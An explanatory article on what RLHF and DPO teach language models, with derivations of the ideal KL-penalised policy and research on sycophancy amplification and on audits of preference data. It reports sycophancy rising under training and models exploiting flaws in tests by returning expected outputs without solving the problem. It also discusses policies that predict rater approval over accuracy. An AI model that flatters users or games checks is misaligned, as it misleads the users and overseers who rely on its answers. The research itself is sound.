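# What training on human feedback encodes in a language model: response patterns or preferences that generalise

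## How human ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. A language model built from a very large body of writing assigns probabilities to text, but its developer still has to make it useful to someone with a question. Nobody has a formula for "helpful", but it is much easier to judge which of two responses is more helpful, and RLHF turns many such judgments into a score that training can raise. Later developers followed the approach OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that people preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

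The method changes how models respond, but it is less clear what they learn. Raters choose particular responses to particular prompts. A model trained on their choices may have learned only the outward form of the responses they liked, or it may have learned what they liked about those responses in a way that carries over to prompts unlike any in the training data. These possibilities can be impossible to tell apart on prompts similar to the training data.

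### One prompt, from base model to policy

The developer starts with a base model, which is trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Given the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", a base model might continue with an answer, but it might also continue with a list of further questions. The researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 1* of a 2026 course on RLHF, illustrates this with the fragment "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, supplied George W. Bush and then went on to list the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant trained from that base, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

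Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. People write example responses, and training raises the probability of each token in them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. The model now responds to the sky question as an assistant would, but only by imitation, and good examples are expensive to write. Examples are also limited in what they can specify, because qualities such as tone, politeness and harmlessness rarely have a single correct response, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

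The developer samples several responses from the SFT model and asks people to compare them. Suppose a rater picks response A, which explains in five bullet points that air molecules scatter blue light more strongly than red, over response B, which wrongly says in one sentence that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea.

In the InstructGPT project, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Their instructions were to work out what the user wanted and to take truthfulness and possible harm into account. Where those aims conflicted, helpfulness came first during training, although the final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Two contractors agreed on a pair about 73% of the time. When evaluating finished models, contractors also marked whether a response invented facts or gave harmful advice,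 but each comparison used for training consists only of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, with no reason for the choice.

A reward model converts these choices into numbers. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs one score, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the scores to the choices:

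P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts an even split. With a gap of 0.5, it predicts that raters choose the higher-scoring response about 62% of the time, rising to about 73% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log σ(winner's score − loser's score). This loss is 0.31 when the winner leads by 1 and 1.31 when it trails by 1, so pairs in the wrong order have the largest effect on the parameters. Because only the gap matters, adding 10 to both scores changes no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to fix the zero point separately, by setting the average score of the human-written examples to 0.

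The language model being trained is now called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) then makes responses that scored better than expected more probable and the others less probable. If a response like A scores well, its physics and its bullet points become more probable together. No rater looks at these new responses. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without any human labels, so the raters' judgment reached the policy only through the reward model.

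That is a weak point, because the reward model learned from a limited range of text. A policy free to pursue its scores can drift towards responses unlike any that raters compared, where a high score means little. Developers therefore subtract a cost, the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The quantity that the policy maximises, on average over its own responses, becomes

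r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability of the response under the policy, and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the reference model, normally the SFT model from which the policy started. The weight β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. With β at 0.1, a response ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model loses 0.23 from its score. A larger β weakens the optimisation and keeps the policy closer to its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty also keeps responses varied, whereas an unrestrained policy might collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

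Their own contribution was a way to drop the separate reward model. For any reward and any β, one policy maximises the penalised score, and the formula for that policy also runs backwards. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response equals β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]. The leftover term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, since both responses answer the same prompt. The rater's choice then depends on nothing but the policy and the reference model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) can train the policy straight from the recorded pairs by minimising

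−log σ( β log[ π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x) ] − β log[ π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x) ] )

where A is the preferred response. Each step pushes the probability of A up and that of B down. The push is strongest for pairs that the policy's implied rewards put in the wrong order: its weight is 0.5 at the start, when policy and reference are identical, and falls to 0.27 once A leads by 1. DPO needs no fresh responses during training, which makes it much simpler to run. It does not escape the assumptions of the older method, however. Liu and colleagues note that it still treats a preference as a single number and still relies on the Bradley-Terry link between gaps and choices. RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference training, that is, training on comparisons of responses.

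### What developers now mix with human ratings

Few current models learn their behaviour from human comparisons alone. According to Lambert, much of the comparison data now comes from AI feedback, in which another model replaces the human rater. Some pairs need neither a human nor a model to judge them. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert gives the example of a request to describe the ocean in lowercase letters only. The developer samples one response with that constraint in the prompt and one without it, and a few lines of code confirm which response complies.

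Other rewards do not use comparisons. In mathematics and programming, developers can check the final answer or run the tests and use the result directly as the reward. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubric rewards, in which a model judge assesses a response against each criterion in an explicit list and the assessments are combined into one score. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, post-training (everything after the base model) aimed to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a published constitution. The company also trained on data generated by other models, and it still uses crowd workers for tasks including "preference selection".

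According to Lambert's history of the field, DPO dominated open models in 2024, automatically checked rewards became prominent in 2025, and training for long tasks with tools followed in 2026. Human preferences are still used but are no longer the main focus.

It is hard to tell how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from human feedback. If a 2026 assistant gives careful, accurate answers on unfamiliar topics, the cause may be human ratings, the constitution, or training on many mathematics problems with checked answers. Separating these causes requires models that differ in only one part of their training, and outsiders rarely have such models from commercial developers. Lambert calls the link from preference data to behaviour largely unaudited.

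### What a single choice leaves open

The rater in the earlier example preferred response A, which was accurate but also long and bulleted. Length and bullets are response patterns, which are outward properties that a reader can recognise without knowing why anyone preferred the response. Tone, agreement with the user and stock phrases of refusal are also response patterns. Preference content is what the rater valued in the response, which we will suppose here was accuracy. The recorded comparison does not distinguish between response patterns and preference content.

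Liu and colleagues write a simple reward model as a weighted sum of features of the response, and observe that comparisons can reveal only those weights that affect differences in reward. Suppose the features are accuracy and bulleted form. If response A has both and response B has neither, the difference in their rewards is the sum of the two weights, so any weights that add up to 1 predict the rater's choice equally well. A new pair can distinguish between these weightings if the two features don't appear together, for example a short, plain answer that is right and a long, bulleted one that is wrong.

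| Weight on accuracy | Weight on bulleted form | Predicted share choosing A over B | Predicted share choosing the plain, accurate answer in the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% |

No amount of extra data of the original kind would help. Real comparisons often have the same problem. Liu and colleagues reproduce one from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, in which a user asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". The preferred response, from GPT-4, named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions can change and recommended checking a recent source. It was more up to date than the other response, but also longer, more cautious and more polite, and any of these differences could explain why it was preferred.

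Sometimes the distinction is unclear. In another of Lambert's examples, the annotator compares two correct answers, "Paris" alone and "Paris" followed by a remark on its history and the Eiffel Tower, and prefers the longer one. A reader may want the extra information, but length is also the easiest feature for a reward model to learn.

Training the policy adds a further ambiguity, because even a reward model that scored only accuracy would make bullet points more probable if the accurate responses in the batch happened to have them. A test of the policy therefore needs a prompt that allows a response to have the rewarded form but false content, such as a request for a bulleted list of reasons why the sky's colour comes from the sea. A model that had acquired only the form could produce a tidy list of falsehoods, while one that had acquired the preference for accuracy would correct the premise,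 with or without bullets. "Preference" here describes behaviour on new inputs and does not imply that the model feels or wants anything.

### Three answers

Some researchers hold that training teaches little more than the format of good responses. The best-known version of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in *LIMA* by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023). Under this hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They inferred that a small set of examples should be enough, and collected 1,000. On this account, the base model already contained the physics in response A, and training taught it to present that physics as an assistant would. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne,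 Patil and colleagues, 2026) criticises the original terms as imprecise and offers a stricter definition. Lambert instead describes post-training as elicitation, the hard work of reaching a limit on performance set by the base model.

Others describe training as changing a character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) starts from the fact that predicting human writing requires some model of the people who write and the characters they write about. A base model can therefore simulate many personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a rater's choice of response A is evidence about who the Assistant is, perhaps someone who knows physics and explains things carefully. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that post-training "elicits rather than installs personas". Marks and colleagues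 leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona accounts for.

A third group holds that training instils preferences that guide behaviour in cases no rater judged. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow instructions to summarise code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although such requests were very rare in its training data. They took this as a sign that their models could "generalize the notion of 'following instructions'". They specified that these preferences came from a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and did not represent human values at large. On this view, a model trained on choices like the one for response A should reject the sea explanation whether it replies in one word, in a bulleted list or in another language.

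A trait that carries over to new prompts could come from a preference that training instilled or a character that it selected. Changes in other traits might distinguish the two. Training that instils a preference for accuracy should mainly change accuracy, whereas training that selects an accurate character should also bring out other traits that tend to accompany accuracy in the people and fictional figures of the pretraining text.

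## What the training objective predicts

There is a formula for the policy that training with a KL penalty would reach if it worked perfectly, given the reward, the reference model and β. That policy shows which responses human ratings should make more common on a given prompt, and by how much, but only for prompts that training covers.

### The ideal policy

For a single prompt x, training looks for the probabilities π(y|x) that maximise average reward minus the penalty:

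Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

where both sums run over all possible responses y. The solution is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The new probability of a response is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). Dividing by Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses y, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why no other policy does better, solve this equation for the reward, as DPO does (the term that depends only on the prompt is β log Z(x)), and substitute the result into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

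β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Z(x) is expensive even to estimate, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, but it drops out of any comparison between two responses to the same prompt:

π*(A|x) / π*(B|x) = [ π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x) ] × exp( (r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / β )

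Ideal training multiplies the odds of A against B by a factor that depends only on the reward gap and β. With a gap of 1 and β at 0.5, the factor is about 7.4. If the reward model gives the same score to a bulleted and a plain version of an answer, the factor is 1 and the odds stay as they were in the reference model. If a response has zero probability under the reference model, no reward can raise that probability.

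### Training as Bayesian updating

In Bayesian inference, a reasoner starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by how well the hypothesis fits the evidence, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The ideal policy has the same form. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, exp(reward/β) as the evidence and the ideal policy as the posterior. In one of its examples, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With β at 1, exp(reward) is the probability that the text is inoffensive, and the ideal policy is the reference model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

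On this reading, the KL penalty is more than a precaution against a flawed reward. Korbak and colleagues stress that without the penalty, the policy would collapse onto its highest-scoring response even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. When training maximises reward alone, any probability given to a lower-scoring response reduces the expected reward. They list cases from translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which models trained this way lost fluency or variety.

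A simple case is a ban on curse words. The posterior gives zero probability to every response that contains a curse and leaves the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. A developer could get the same distribution without training, by sampling from the reference model and discarding the responses with curses.

On the Bayesian reading, the ideal policy contains only responses that the reference model could already produce, and training selects among them. This selection can change content as well as format. For example, the reference model can usually produce both a correct explanation of the sky's colour and a false one, and training can move probability from the false one to the correct one. The reward determines whether training selects responses by form or by content.

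Korbak and colleagues also distinguish choosing a target distribution from approximating it. If a model writes neat lists of false claims, the reward may have favoured lists, or the target may have been good but training approximated it poorly.

Real training runs only approximate π*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance from its starting point. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why average reward in real runs grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its exact size.

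### When a behaviour becomes more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the ideal policy to work out when training makes a particular behaviour more frequent. They concentrate on sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Let g(x, y) measure how strongly a response shows the behaviour. Its average under the ideal policy is the reference model's average of g × exp(r/β), divided by Z(x). Subtracting the reference model's average of g gives

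average of g under π* − average of g under π_ref = Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z(x)

The covariance is taken over the reference model's own responses. It is positive when responses that show the behaviour tend to have higher values of exp(r/β), and only then does the behaviour become more common. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the strength of optimisation, so their β is 1 divided by the penalty weight in these formulas.)

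If each response either agrees with the user or corrects them, the identity becomes

change in the rate of agreement = p (1 − p) (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

Here p is the share of the reference model's responses that agree, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among those responses, and m₀ is the same average among the corrections.

In one of their test prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. Suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time, the reward is 1.0 for agreeing and 0.5 for correcting the user, and β is 0.5. Then m₁ is e², or 7.39, m₀ is e, or 2.72, and Z is 0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8 × 2.72, or 3.65. The change is 0.2 × 0.8 × 4.67 / 3.65, or about 0.20, so agreement rises from 20% to about 40%. With the same rewards and β, a model that started at 1% would reach only about 2.7%.

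Training multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.72 in both cases. Odds of 1 to 4 become 2.72 to 4, whereas odds of 1 to 99 become 2.72 to 99. In the formula, the starting rate enters through p(1 − p), which is 0.16 in the first case and 0.0099 in the second. The same bias in the reward therefore does much less harm to a model that almost never agreed with the false belief, as long as the penalty remains fairly strong:

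| Agreement before training | After, β = 2 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 20% | 24% | 40% | 97% |
| 50% | 56% | 73% | 99% |

When optimisation is weak (β is large), the change is approximately p(1 − p)/β times the mean reward gap, which is the average reward for agreement minus the average reward for correction. At β = 2 this gives 0.16 × 0.5 / 2, or 4 percentage points, close to the exact value of 4.3.

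Under stronger optimisation, rare responses with very high rewards can outweigh the average rewards. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a case in which every agreeing response earns 1, while most corrections earn 0 and a few earn a large reward. Suppose that 5% of corrections earn 5, so the average correction earns 0.25. From a starting rate of 20%, agreement rises to about 22% at β = 5 but falls to about 8% at β = 1, where optimisation is stronger and the few high-reward corrections dominate. Similarly, a reward that favours correction on average can increase sycophancy if a few agreeing responses earn very high rewards.

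The identity applies to any response pattern, not only agreement. For example, the question about the sky might have ten equally likely responses, of which four are accurate and bulleted, one is accurate and plain, one is inaccurate and bulleted, and four are inaccurate and plain. If the reward is 1 for accuracy and 0 otherwise, and β is 1, ideal training raises accuracy from 50% to 73%. It also raises the share of bulleted responses from 50% to 64%, although the reward does not depend on bullets. Among accurate responses, the share with bullets stays at four in five. An increase in a response pattern after training is therefore weak evidence that raters or the reward model favoured that pattern.

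### From biased raters to a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues trace the mean reward gap to comparisons in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each of these mixed pairs, they take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing response, log[P / (1 − P)], where P is the probability of that preference. Their measure of rater bias, B(x), is the average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs, with the responses drawn from the reference model. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, the mean reward gap equals B(x).

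This measure can differ from a simple majority. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth, perhaps dangerously wrong, wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in about 54% of mixed pairs. But B(x) is about −0.09, because the tenth response's lopsided losses outweigh the other nine's narrow wins, so the reward favours correction on average.

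Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. For that case, Shapira and colleagues prove that the mean reward gap is at least

B(x) − ε / [ δ (1 − δ) ]

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choices between mixed pairs, and all the probabilities involved lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ at 0.1 and an average error of 2 percentage points, B(x) must exceed 0.22 to guarantee a reward that favours agreement. That corresponds to raters preferring agreement about 56% of the time, if they do so equally in every pair. Below the threshold, the sign can differ: in one constructed example, B(x) is about 0.32 and the reward gap is about −0.07.

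The bias favours whatever view the user expresses, so it can be positive for prompts on both sides of an issue. Balancing a dataset between political positions would not remove it. Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions are an important cause, the bias should be greatest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

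They also derive a correction to the reward. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference model does, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum. Training reaches it if the developer subtracts a fixed amount, λ, from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief, where

λ = max{ 0, β log( m₁ / m₀ ) }

In the muscle example, λ is 0.5 × log(7.39 / 2.72), or 0.5. The penalty removes the reward gap and returns agreement to 20%. It only prevents agreement from increasing, so a model that was already sycophantic stays sycophantic. A separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, and Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value for all prompts that contain false beliefs. Either version needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and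 colleagues did not train a model with the correction.

### Testing the predicted direction

Shapira and colleagues tested the earlier steps using factual questions from existing benchmarks. They added pressure from a user, who either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, using different system instructions (directions given to the model before the user's message) for each group. They then scored the responses with public reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

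Agreement received a higher average reward than correction on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The proportion was similar across the reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. This minority is large enough to matter if users often state mistaken beliefs.

The instructions may have made the agreeing responses more encouraging or less hedged as well, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the measured gap may therefore reflect a preference for a certain style. The instructed responses may also differ from those a reference model would give without those instructions, which are the responses the formula uses.

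A second test avoids part of this problem. In best-of-N selection, a developer samples N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Like KL-penalised training, this favours high-scoring responses, and a larger N makes the optimisation stronger. Each response receives a weight of N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the model's responses that score no higher. At N = 16, a response near the top has a weight of almost 16, while a median response has a weight of about 0.0005.

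Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher earlier, and applied best-of-N to ordinary responses from a different model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A public model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT model it started from, although its training reward may have differed from the rewards they measured.

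The test supports the account of how a reward selects among responses to a given prompt. Because best-of-N changes no parameters, the test cannot show what a network would carry over to other prompts.

### How credit reaches individual tokens

Actual training approaches the ideal policy through many small updates. In the basic policy-gradient method, the update from one sampled response is proportional to

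A(x, y) × Σ ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

where the sum runs over the tokens y_t of the response. Each gradient term, marked ∇, is the direction in parameter space that makes a token more probable given the tokens before it. The advantage, A(x, y), is how much better the response scored than expected. Since A multiplies the whole sum, a good score makes every token in the response more probable and a poor score makes every token less probable.

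Variation across samples separates the useful tokens from the rest. Suppose that four accurate responses each have an advantage of +1 and four inaccurate ones −1. A greeting that appears in two responses of each kind receives two pushes up and two down, which cancel. Bullets that appear in three accurate responses and one inaccurate one receive a net push of +2, and the correct explanation, present in all four accurate responses, receives +4. Chance associations with reward in one batch tend to cancel over later batches, but a feature that regularly occurs with reward continues to become more likely. In each update, the net push reflects the covariance in the previous formulas.

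PPO estimates the expected final reward at each token, so it can give tokens different advantages. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) points out that when these estimates are small compared with the final reward, most tokens in a response still have advantages of the same sign. A few patterns that strongly influence the reward model can then dominate the updates.

The errors can be substantial in long or technical outputs. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives the example of a database query in which only the selected column is wrong, but an existing method credits the entire query because other rewards outweigh the penalty. *R$^3$L* (2026) describes the opposite problem in tasks with many steps, where a failure at the last step suppresses correct earlier reasoning. To avoid this, it compares two attempts that share a beginning and updates only the part after they diverge. *Towards better dense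 rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) divides the final reward among parts of the response using Shapley values, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among contributors.

Such methods identify more accurately which tokens were responsible for a score, but they do not recover the rater's reason. If a reward model gives higher scores to responses with bullets, better credit assignment will direct more of the reward to the bullets.

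### Whether reward becomes the model's goal

Alex Turner's 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" began a dispute about whether a model trained to maximise reward wants reward. Turner argued that in policy-gradient methods such as PPO, reward acts as a multiplier on updates. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the updates strengthen the computations that led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. They would strengthen a desire for reward only if that desire had helped to produce the behaviour.

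One reply is that training selects for policies that earn high reward, and a policy that seeks reward should earn the most. Turner answers that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. This is the same ambiguity as between accuracy and bullets, except that the policy might also learn to pursue the reward itself.

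The writer gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's argument was about methods that do not plan with a model of the world, and other critics doubt that it extends to capable agents that do. Critics also cite language models that exploit flaws in their tests, for example by writing code that returns the expected outputs without solving the problem. Turner considers this an unintended solution to the task, not an attempt to raise the reward signal for its own sake. He has conceded, however, that training could strengthen a language model's reasoning about reward, because the model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. His original argument assumed that a system has no concept of reward early in training.

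Distinguishing the training algorithm from the policy it produces resolves part of the disagreement. The algorithm is designed to increase expected reward, but a policy can earn high reward for several reasons. It may track accuracy, reproduce the form of accurate responses, or predict what a rater would approve of. A policy that predicts approval would behave like one that tracks accuracy except where raters cannot check the facts.

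### What the formula leaves to the network

Shapira and colleagues derive the ideal policy by letting the probabilities for each prompt vary freely, as if the policy were a table with one row per prompt. A table with the ideal probabilities in the rows that training covered and the reference model's probabilities in the rest would maximise the training objective with no transfer to other prompts. In a real network, an update on one prompt changes parameters that the network also uses for others, so some transfer is likely, but the formula does not determine what transfers.

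The comparisons do not settle the question either, because many reward functions fit them. Some differences between these functions are harmless. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor, as Rafailov and colleagues show, the ideal policy. The ambiguity matters when reward functions agree on the responses raters compared but disagree on others.

A reward for accuracy and a reward for bullets fit the rater's original choice equally well, but they predict different responses to the earlier request for a bulleted list of reasons why the sky's colour comes from the sea. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write the list or a short correction. With β at 0.5 and a reward of 1 for the rewarded feature, the ideal policy gives the correction 88% of the time under the accuracy reward and 12% of the time under the bullet reward.

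Where the training objective does not favour one outcome over another, there is evidence that earlier training partly determines the result. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of open models, favoured different values, and that these differences came partly from their base models. More preference data reduced the difference, but in one type of reward model a marked gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also found that the base model affects a reward model's preferences independently of the preference data.

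Reinforcement learning also favours policies close to the starting model, even without a KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning that used only a right-or-wrong reward, training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the model's earlier abilities much better. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. A simple curve relating the two accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image task.

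The image task shows how reinforcement learning favours solutions close to the original network. Any even digit was a correct answer to a picture of an even digit, so many different policies were perfect. SFT trained the network towards one arbitrary set of correct labels. Reinforcement learning sampled the network's own answers and reinforced the correct ones, which led to a solution closer to its original behaviour. When Shenfeld and colleagues instead used SFT with the correct labels closest to the network's original answers, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

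To find the cause, they compared four training methods on the science questions. The two on-policy methods, which train the model on responses it has just generated, kept it closer to the starting model than the two that train on fixed responses. Within each pair, penalising wrong answers made little difference. One of the fixed-response methods, SimPO, is closely related to DPO, which suggests that DPO may also lack the bias towards nearby solutions, although they did not test it.

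Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. If every response is available to the policy, that policy is the starting model's distribution with the wrong answers removed, as in Korbak and colleagues' ban on curse words. A model that usually used bullets in its correct answers would still usually use them after training.

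These experiments used checkable tasks and no human ratings, so they do not show how strong the effect is with a learned reward model. The KL divergence is also computed only on the new task's prompts, so two policies could earn the same reward and be equally close to the starting model on those prompts, yet respond differently to a request for a list of falsehoods.

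## What preference data and reward models favour

The formulas in the previous section take the reward as given, but in practice it depends on which comparisons and which reward model are used. Researchers can audit both before training a policy, to find which properties of a response predict a rater's choice and to check whether the reward model weighs those properties as people do.

### What separates preferred from rejected responses

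*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for auditing preference data without a list of suspected influences, such as length or politeness. The simplest audit starts from such a list and cannot find anything missing from it. The method separates a dataset's measurable preferences, the ways its paired responses differ, from its expressed preferences, the differences that predict which response is chosen. For example, a preference for bullets is not measurable if both responses in every pair use them.

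The method has three steps. A text-embedding model first converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one response's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites such data as a few active and more interpretable features, then learns 32 features for the dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair. Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the difference in words, for example "uses emojis". A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results do not match its activity. Finally, they fit a logistic regression for each feature:

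P(A preferred to B) = σ( a + w z + c ℓ )

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and a, w and c are fitted. Because the equation includes length, w reflects what the feature adds beyond making a response longer. Movva and colleagues convert w into a change in win rate, which is the average change in the predicted chance that the rater will choose a response when it has more of the feature than the other response.

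They applied the method to seven datasets. These include HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness; LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers; Community Alignment, whose responses come from one model prompted to express diverse values; and Reddit discussions.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
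|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Gives actionable steps over abstract advice | +17 | 15% |
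| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 | 10% |

These features capture much of what is predictable about the choices. They score 0.67 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for a reward model with 3 billion parameters. Some Community Alignment raters also wrote down their reasons, which the method never used. About 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

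Raters in all the datasets tended to favour direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. In Community Alignment, directness raised the win rate by 36 points, while writing in paragraphs instead of bullets lowered it by 48. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and some reversed between datasets. Raters favoured flippant jokes on Reddit and LMArena but penalised them in HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF raters preferred responses that deflected unethical requests, whereas LMArena voters penalised refusals more than anything else. Developers often mix such datasets, so they may train a single reward model on opposite preferences about the same response pattern.

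The preference against refusals carries over into reward models. Movva and colleagues trained one on LMArena data and tested it on safety questions. It chose the safe response 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere.

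Community Alignment's raters tended to reject responses that mentioned sustainability, a clear example of a response pattern that differs from the preference behind it. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because about three quarters of the raters placed themselves at the political centre or left. Movva and colleagues read the response pairs and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. The raters were probably rejecting irrelevance, but a reward model could learn from their choices to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

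Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because correctness might dominate raters' choices and partly because text embeddings are unlikely to capture it. So although formatting is prominent in these results, they don't show that raters care more about format than accuracy.

### Agreement and truth

An earlier audit, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), did include truthfulness. Sharma, Tong and colleagues scored pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on a set of features, then used those features to predict which response raters chose. Their regression was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, raters were somewhat more likely to choose a response that matched the user's beliefs, but they also favoured truthful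 responses.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) revisited the question using a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. In HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and the LMArena data, preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average, and ties were common. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Raters who favour agreement with a correct user may be rewarding accuracy, so simply counting the preferred responses that agree with the user overstates the pressure towards sycophancy.

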